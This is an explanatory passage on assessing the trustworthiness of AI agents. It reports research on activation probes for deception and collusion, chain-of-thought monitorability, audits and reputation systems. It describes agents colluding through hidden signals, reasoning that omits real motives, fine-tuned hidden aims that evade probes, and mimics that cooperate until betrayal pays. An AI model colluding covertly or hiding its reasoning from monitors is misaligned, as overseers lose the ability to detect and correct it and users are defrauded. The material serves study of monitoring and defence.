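As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that estimates something about the model from these numbers, such as whether it is lying. To train one, researchers record activations from two groups of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a weighted sum of the activations so that deceptive answers score higher than honest ones. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, scored activations from three of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, an open model, at the end of each message and averaged the three scores.

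Whoever uses the probe must also choose the score at which it raises an alarm. A higher threshold flags fewer honest cases but misses more dishonest ones. To compare probes, researchers can fix the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest cases flagged, and report the share of dishonest cases caught at that rate. Many studies instead report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many dishonest cases when false alarms must be rare. One of Mohsin and Rahman's probes had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only 45 per cent of dishonest cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

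### How often a flag is right

Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of mimics and flags 5 per cent of cooperative agents, and an auditor applies it to 1,000 agents, 100 of which are mimics.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimics | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Cooperative agents | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged agents, 90 are mimics, so two thirds of the probe's flags are correct. If 1 per cent of all agents were mimics, only 15 per cent of its flags would be correct, because there would be far more cooperative agents to flag by mistake. An auditor who published every flag as proof of dishonesty would falsely accuse many honest businesses.

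A clean result is more reliable here, since only 10 of the 865 unflagged agents are mimics. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, which would raise Alice's odds from 6:1 to 57:1, far above the 16:1 she needs for the large deal. A flag would lower her odds to 1:3.

The value of a clean result depends mainly on how many mimics the probe misses. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a probe must catch about 63 per cent of mimics before a clean result is enough for Alice. If it catches only 45 per cent, a clean result raises her odds to only about 11 to 1. She might do better with a lower threshold, which would catch more mimics but also lose her some deals with honest companies.

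### Probes for deception and collusion

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions, written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but they were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time on models with more than 7 billion weights, and more than 90 per cent of the time on versions trained to reason. If a probe is equally accurate on honest and deceptive arguments, an accuracy of 75 per cent gives a clean result a likelihood ratio of 3, which is just enough for Alice's large deal.

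However, arguing for a wrong answer is very different from planning a theft, and these probes were sensitive to wording. According to Mohsin and Rahman, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.30 when Boxo and colleagues removed the words that stated the behaviour. Mohsin and Rahman also note that deception probes can flag honest text that merely discusses deception.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues used probes on groups of agents in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026). Four agents debated a question and voted between two options. In half of the runs, two of them had agreed in a private channel to push the worse option. The researchers scored each agent with a probe and combined the scores in several ways, for example by subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

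They trained the probes on these committees and then tested them on other tasks, using four open models. In one task, two agents cheated at blackjack by hiding the card count in ordinary table talk. The best method for each model separated cheating from honest games almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 cheating games even when given examples. But no method was best in every case, and a user would have to choose one in advance.

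The probes did worse on six less similar kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news. On these tasks, the best method caught only 38 per cent of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This figure is rough because, with only 36 honest runs, a 1 per cent limit allowed no false alarms.

Rose and colleagues also tested agents that nobody had told to collude. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded, for instance by approving the other's work anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance at finding these rounds, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. An agent mentioned the coordination in writing in only two of the 229 rounds. The researchers don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly, so the probes may have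 had no dishonest intent to find.

### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In the committee experiments, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent had decided. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and a note saying they had refused it. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from these refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46.

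Mohsin and Rahman then trained two better probes. For the first, they included refusers among the honest examples. For the second, they gave every agent the same instruction, let each decide whether to follow it, and trained the probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. The table shows how well both probes did in committee debates before the vote.

| | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
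|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 19–45% |

The first probe performs very well only while the instruction is in the text that the model is processing, which suggests that it mostly detected the instruction. It also flagged 59 per cent of the runs in which colluders had received the instruction but never acted on it. The second probe detects something of the decision itself, but it misses more than half of the attempts. Adding honest agents to its training raised its detection rate from 19 to 45 per cent, while adding more examples of agents that joined did not help. It still raised false alarms over agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons.

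An instruction is still worth detecting if Alice can't see it. If the company has told its assistant to rob her, she would want to know even before finding out whether the assistant means to obey. Mohsin and Rahman also expect such probes to help find instructions that a monitor can't see. In 57 per cent of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the bad option before the vote, so the public debate would have been no help. The first probe caught 77 per cent of those attempts.

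When a probe runs matters as much as how good it is. In these experiments, the colluders received the same input as an honest agent until the instruction to collude arrived, and the probe usually flagged them in that same round. The company could likewise wait until Alice offers the large deal before giving the order to steal, so a probe would have to run during that deal, before any money moved.

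A company could also train the aim into the model's weights. Mohsin and Rahman did this by fine-tuning a model on colluders' replies after removing the instruction. The altered agents voted for the bad option 96 per cent of the time, and unaltered ones never did. Both probes gave the altered agents higher scores, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.93, but the old thresholds no longer worked. The first probe flagged every group that contained altered agents, but also 21 to 28 per cent of the honest groups. The second flagged no honest groups, but it caught only 14 per cent of the groups with altered agents.

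False alarm rates also rose on new tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the first probe between committee debates and code reviews, a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms produced 2.5 to 4 per cent. They could correct this with honest examples from the new task, but such examples may be scarce for a deal as large as Alice's.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out a chain of thought in ordinary text before they answer, so a reader can check it for signs of a plan. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warn that monitoring misses some misconduct and that the opportunity may not last. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

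Written reasoning is most likely to match the causes of an action when the model needs it to do the task. A model that can't solve a problem in one step has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so a reader sees part of the calculation. An assistant might have to plan in writing to fake a malfunction, move Alice's $150,000 through several accounts and keep its story consistent. But it can make a simple choice, such as whether to keep a promise, without writing anything. Its text may then leave out the real reason or give a respectable one that didn't affect the choice.

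A tester can check for this by changing something that alters the model's behaviour and seeing whether its reasoning mentions the change. Such interventions are one of the three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In a similar experiment by Perrault and Wilder, summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning left out some of the motives that had changed its choices. An incriminating plan in an agent's reasoning is strong evidence against it, but innocent reasoning is weaker evidence in its favour because it may leave out a motive.

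The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what advanced models are doing. Part of the cause seems to lie in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it predicts by perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their steps down. Such models can do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence of the link between lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning.

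Wang and colleagues call the ability to reason without writing an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, because a model with that ability may still write out its reasoning. Developers may also be able to reverse some of the decline in how informative written reasoning is. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and the reasoning became more informative in all three. But a company that wants its assistant to cheat has no reason to use this training.

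### Who can look inside

Alice will rarely see any of this evidence herself. Only someone who runs a model's weights can record its activations, and Mohsin and Rahman note that their probes can't be used on closed models that customers reach over the internet. If the company rents its assistant's model from a developer, it may not have access to the activations either. All the probe studies above used open models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

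Raw reasoning is often private too. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) stresses the importance of protecting exact reasoning traces. If the company did send Alice what it called its assistant's reasoning, she couldn't tell whether the assistant had written it or whether the company had removed the incriminating parts, so the transcript would be no better than any other unverified claim.

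So Alice usually gets a report from someone with better access, such as the developer or an outside tester. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's admission that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The admission is fairly credible because it doesn't flatter the product. As outside testers, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on models that the UK institute examined before their release. But both reports describe a model in general, whereas Alice needs to know about one company's assistant, with that company's instructions.

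Suppose an auditor examines the assistant with the probe that catches 90 per cent of mimics and has a 5 per cent false alarm rate. If Alice trusts the auditor completely, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the auditor passes every client without looking, a mimic gets a clean report 28 per cent of the time and a cooperative company 96 per cent, so the ratio falls to about 3.4, which is still enough for the large deal. If that chance is 40 per cent, the ratio falls to 2.1, which is too low.

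A better probe can't make up for a bad auditor. With a 20 per cent chance of a worthless audit, even a flawless probe would give a ratio of only 5, because one mimic in five would still pass. These figures assume that mimics and honest companies choose auditors the same way. If mimics can find out which auditors don't look, they will all use those auditors, and a clean report from an auditor Alice knows nothing about will be almost no evidence that a company is honest.

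## Combining the evidence and deciding how much to check

Besides an auditor's report, Alice may be able to get other evidence, such as a second audit, references from former clients or a bond. Each takes time or money, so before she asks for one, she needs to know whether it would add anything to what she already has and whether the result could change her decision.

### When a second check adds information

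After 20 good rounds, the odds that Alice's company was cooperative rather than a mimic were 6 to 1. Suppose that 80 per cent of cooperative companies and 20 per cent of mimics pass a certain audit. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises her odds to 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96. That is enough for the deal on which she could lose $400,000. But if the company now proposes a deal on which she could lose $1 million for the same $25,000 gain, her threshold becomes 1,000/1,025, or about 0.976, which means odds of 40 to 1.

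She could pay a second auditor whose pass rates are the same. The table shows her position if the company passes.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability | Average result of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 24 to 1 | 0.960 | −$16,000 |
| Two independent audits | 96 to 1 | 0.990 | +$14,400 |
| Two audits that the same companies pass | 24 to 1 | 0.960 | −$16,000 |

Alice can multiply the ratios only if the audits are independent, meaning that a mimic that fools one auditor is no more likely to fool the other. If both auditors use the same software, a mimic that has learned to fool it passes both audits, and Alice learns nothing from the second pass. She should accept the deal on the basis of the two certificates only if the audits are independent.

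Most pairs of checks fall in between. If 80 per cent of cooperative companies pass the second audit, two passes are enough for the $1 million deal as long as no more than 48 per cent of the mimics that passed the first audit also pass the second. Alice will rarely know the mimics' pass rate, but she can ask how a mimic would get through each check. Her own record of the company and other clients' ratings both come from ordinary deals, so a patient mimic does well on both. An activation probe may catch a mimic that recognises simulations, but a company that hands over a fake copy of its program defeats both the probe and the simulation.

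A company can also choose which evidence to show. Suppose it privately orders three independent audits and shows Alice only one that it passed. Almost every cooperative company passes at least one of the three, but so do 49 per cent of mimics. The certificate now has a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 4, which is too low even for the $400,000 deal.

### Four sources in one score

Computer scientists worked on combining evidence long before agents ran on language models. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, describe a system called FIRE that draws on four sources:

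- the agent's own dealings with the partner
- reports from witnesses, which the agent collects itself
- references, which the partner collects from past clients and presents
- rules about roles, such as trusting any agent with the same owner.

Each source produces a score from −1 to +1 and a reliability from 0 to 1. For the sources that use ratings, the score is an average that gives recent ratings more weight. Reliability rises with the number of ratings and falls when they vary widely. FIRE then averages the four scores, weighting each by its reliability and by an importance that the user sets. Suppose Alice's own dealings score 1 with a reliability of 0.9, and witnesses' reports score 0.5 with a reliability of 0.3. If she gives both sources equal importance, the combined score is (0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5)/1.2, or 0.875.

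References were especially useful to newcomers. In a simulated market with 100 providers and 500 customers, agents that used references did better after five interactions than agents that relied on their own experience did after more than 100. Huynh and colleagues note that a partner will present only its best references, which probably overstate its quality. They also assumed that everyone reported honestly, which they call unrealistic for an open market.

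An average of favourable scores can't be higher than the best of them, so two sources that each give a 0.96 probability of cooperation average to 0.96. That is right for two audits that the same companies pass, but too low for two independent audits.

### Witnesses who may be lying

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) deals with dishonest witnesses. It starts from the same calculation as the beta reputation system, and the agent consults witnesses only when it has too little experience of its own for a confident estimate. Simply adding each witness's counts of good and bad outcomes to the agent's own works only if the witnesses are independent and truthful and the partner treats everyone alike. A liar could also claim vast experience. In one of the paper's examples, a single report of about 10,000 dealings, half of them bad, lowers an estimate from 0.66 to 0.51.

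TRAVOS therefore checks each witness's reports against what happened later. If a witness says that a partner is about 90 per cent reliable, the system looks at how partners behaved towards the agent after that witness gave similar figures for them. It uses this record to estimate the probability that the new report is accurate, and discounts the report accordingly. For example, if a witness reports 19 good outcomes and one bad one, and the probability of accuracy is 0.5, TRAVOS counts the report as only about 3.1 good outcomes and 0.7 bad ones.

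Teacy and colleagues tested this with 20 witnesses, some of whom reported the opposite of the truth. When half of them lied, TRAVOS did better than assuming every partner was reliable half the time. When all of them lied, it did worse than that assumption but better than a rival method that ignores reports far from the average.

Discounting a witness's reports relies on the witness's track record, so a witness can also act like a mimic, reporting honestly until a lie is worth telling. Honest witnesses also can't expose a patient mimic if they have seen it only in ordinary deals. Teacy and colleagues assume that an agent's behaviour doesn't change over time, but say this assumption is often unsafe.

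### Keeping uncertainty separate

A probability of 0.5 can describe a company with no record, or one with 50 good outcomes and 50 bad ones. Subjective logic, which Jøsang introduced in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, distinguishes the two. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, by Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, reports that many trust systems have adopted it as their core.

An opinion in subjective logic consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, which is the probability to assume without evidence. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* gives the formula for turning an opinion into a single probability:

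expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty.

A common way of converting counts into opinions gives a company with 20 good outcomes out of 20 a belief of 20/22 and an uncertainty of 2/22. With a base rate of 0.5, its expected probability is 0.955, which matches the beta formula. In a market where only one stranger in ten is reliable, the base rate is 0.1 and the expected probability is 0.918.

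Subjective logic also has different rules for combining sources, depending on how they are related. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) explains that cumulative fusion adds the sources' evidence, while averaging fusion averages it. Alice should add the evidence if two witnesses each saw a different set of 20 good deals, but average it if both are describing the same 20. Adding in the second case would count every deal twice and raise her estimate from 0.955 to 0.976, just enough for the $1 million deal. Low uncertainty means only that there is a lot of evidence, which may not be relevant to a deal of that size.

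There is little recent evidence that combining sources improves results. In *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026), learning agents played 25 rounds against each of 47 strategies. Agents using a method like TRAVOS averaged 63.3 points and agents using only their own experience averaged 61.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents using only witnesses' reports scored exactly the same as those using the TRAVOS-like method, so the experiment doesn't show that combining experience with reports helped.

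A language model can also judge the evidence as a whole. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used language models to predict who would trust whom in five real networks. The models did better than fixed formulas but worse than systems trained on many labelled examples. They were also vulnerable to attackers who tampered with the data.

### When one failure should be decisive

A high rating can't make up for a failed identity check. Suppose the company has top scores for honesty, price and speed, but can't prove that it holds the cryptographic key those ratings belong to. If each top score counts as +1 and the failed identity check as −1, with equal weights, the average is 0.5, which looks fairly good. But the ratings may belong to another company, in which case they are no evidence about this one.

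*Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) describes security measures, central authorities and reputation as complementary, since each deals with different problems. A valid identity shows who the company is, but not how well it behaves.

Requiring a pass on every check would avoid the problems of averaging, but it would also turn away many cooperative partners. A cooperative partner that passes each of four independent checks 95 per cent of the time will pass all four only 81 per cent of the time. If the pass rate for each check is 80 per cent, that falls to 41 per cent. A strict requirement makes most sense for checks that the other evidence depends on, such as proof of identity or an attestation that the audited program is the one now running.

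For other checks, multiplying likelihood ratios gives a serious failure enough weight without a special rule. Suppose one cooperative company in 1,000 fails a certain check, but half of all mimics do. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.002, which would reduce Alice's odds from 96 to 1 to about 1 to 5. If instead a fifth of cooperative companies and four fifths of mimics fail a check, one failure only cancels out one pass on an independent check with the same failure rates.

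### What a check is worth

A check is worth the difference between what Alice can expect to earn with it and without it. At a probability of 0.857, she would turn down the $400,000 deal and earn nothing, so a perfect check is worth about $21,400, the same as an exact simulation. She should pay less for an imperfect one, because it rejects some honest companies and lets some mimics through.

| Cooperative companies that pass | Mimics that pass | Probability after a pass | Most that Alice should pay |
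|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.000 | $21,400 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.983 | $14,600 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.960 | $5,700 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.923 | nothing |

A pass on the last check would double her odds to 12 to 1, but she needs 16 to 1, so she would turn down the deal whatever the result. On an ordinary deal, even a perfect check for mimics would be useless, because a patient mimic would keep its promise anyway.

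Checks can also be valuable together even when each is worthless alone. On the $1 million deal, one audit with pass rates of 80 and 20 per cent is never enough, but two independent audits are together worth $8,000 before fees. Alice should order them one at a time and stop if the company fails the first. Under that plan, they are worth buying if each costs less than about $4,700.

### Whether language models buy the right checks

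In Chen's survival game, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked too much and scored worst. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) tested judgement about how much to check more directly, using 324 scenarios in which a model makes three consecutive decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it or pay for a backup. The prompt states the partner's chance of success and all the costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

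In one scenario, a partner has a 70 per cent chance of being good at a type of job. A good partner succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent. If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good rises to 87.5 per cent. A software change may then alter its ability, which lowers the figure to 72.5 per cent. Its chance of success on the final job is 73.5 per cent. Failure would mean a loss of 12, so delegating has an expected loss of 3.18, slightly less than the 3.50 for a backup. If the partner had failed the first job, the backup would have the lower expected loss. The partner also does a different type of job in between, but that result is not evidence about the final one, so a model should ignore it.

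The table shows how often each model made the best choice at all three steps, how often it bought a test when it shouldn't have, and how often it accepted a small loss at the start to learn something worth more later.

| Model | All three choices best | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Paid to learn when worthwhile (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
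| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

Some of the errors by DeepSeek and Qwen were replies that the software couldn't read.

Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Others reduced later losses, but by less than their fee. In one scenario, a test with a fee of 0.30 reduced later losses by only 0.046, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. Haiku also skipped a worthwhile test in 8 of 42 scenarios, and Qwen did so in 5.

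Ordinary work can also reveal how good a partner is. In a route-planning scenario, a model could reserve the routes recommended by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both routes cost slightly less at first (1.837 compared with 1.860), but the model would then know only that at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which reduced the total cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet and Haiku each reserved both routes. In seven pairs of similar scenarios, Sonnet bought the useful audit whenever a separate audit was offered, but never chose to learn through the work itself.

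An agent can also react to evidence in the right direction and still pay for too much protection. In a scenario about contracts, the best choice after a success was a basic contract. After a failure, it was a performance contract, which costs more but can encourage extra effort. Gemini and Sonnet were rightly more cautious after a failure, but they chose too much protection in both cases: the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

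Some models also helped the wrong partner. In an assembly task, help would have raised one partner's success rate from 55 to 77.5 per cent and the other's from 69 to about 85 per cent. Sonnet helped the first partner, whose success rate would improve more, but the second partner mattered more to the later work, so this choice raised the expected cost from 12.4 to 14.3.

Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probabilities for the partner's hidden state in 24 of the scenarios. In comparisons between matching situations, Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. An agent that knows the right probability may still need help turning it into a decision, such as a program that calculates the expected loss of each option.

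These scenarios are easier than Alice's problem in some ways. The prompt gives the model the success rates and costs, and the partners mostly fail by chance rather than because they gain from betrayal. Each model played each scenario only once, so the results don't show how much its choices vary between runs.

### What models assume about strangers

A real agent has to supply its own starting odds. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) used a trust game to try to measure the starting assumptions of 20 language models. Player A sends some of $10 to player B, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and B decides how much to return. A profits only if B returns more than a third of what it receives.

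The researchers gave a model the results of five such games and asked it to predict what fraction B would return in another. They used this prediction to generate five new results, gave those to the model in a fresh prompt, and repeated the process 30 times. Because only five results carry over each time, the effect of the original ones fades, and the predictions settle into a pattern that reflects the model's own assumptions.

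In experiments with people, B returns 37.2 per cent on average, so trusting a stranger earns a small profit. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, as if there were two kinds of player.

Descriptions of the players also mattered. Yan and colleagues described player A as high or low in warmth and competence, and asked GPT-4.1 to predict how much B would return. According to their fitted model, the prediction was about 18 per cent if A was cold and incompetent, 20 per cent if cold but competent, 35 per cent if warm but incompetent, and 45 per cent if warm and competent. This measures how well GPT-4.1 expects others to treat a person, not whether it would trust that person with money. But if an agent's own trust also depends on warmth, a mimic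 can benefit from a friendly description, which is easy to write.

Any of these starting assumptions may be wrong for a market of AI agents. Even the human average comes from experiments in which people played for small sums, and it is little evidence about companies that choose their agents' instructions. The histories of similar companies, if available, are a better starting point.

### Raising the stakes in steps

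Alice can also risk less money instead of looking for more evidence. Suppose she can split the $400,000 deal into four equal instalments and see whether the company has kept its promise before she pays the next one. She then never has more than $100,000 at risk. Even if a mimic would betray her on the first instalment, her threshold falls to 100/125, or 0.8. Her probability of 0.857 is now above the threshold, so on average accepting earns her about $7,100 instead of losing her $35,700.

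If she can't split the deal, she might start with small deals and make each one larger than the last. This exposes careless partners while little money is at stake, but it gives a patient mimic a reason to wait for a larger deal before betraying her. Suppose she offers the company three deals, at one, two and four times the usual size. In a deal of the usual size, the company earns $25,000 from cooperating and $150,000 from betraying her.

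| When the company betrays Alice | What it earns in total |
|---|---|
| On the first deal | 150 |
| On the second deal | 325 |
| On the third deal | 675 |
| Never | 175 |

A selfish company that knows Alice's plan will cooperate on the first two deals and betray her on the third. Waiting is more attractive when the deals grow faster. If each deal is twice the size of the last, the company will betray Alice early only if it values the next deal at less than about 42 per cent of an equal deal now, perhaps because it doubts that the next one will happen. If each deal is only 10 per cent larger, that threshold is about 76 per cent, so slower growth exposes more selfish companies before the sums become large.

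It also helps if the deals level off in size instead of building up to one large final deal, because expecting many more deals of the same size can keep even a selfish company honest.

Gradual exposure also depends on discovering a betrayal before the next step. The small firm could send the agent that cleans its data 100 customer records, then 1,000, then the rest. But if the agent copies each batch and waits to sell them all together, every file will come back properly cleaned and the firm will see no reason to stop.
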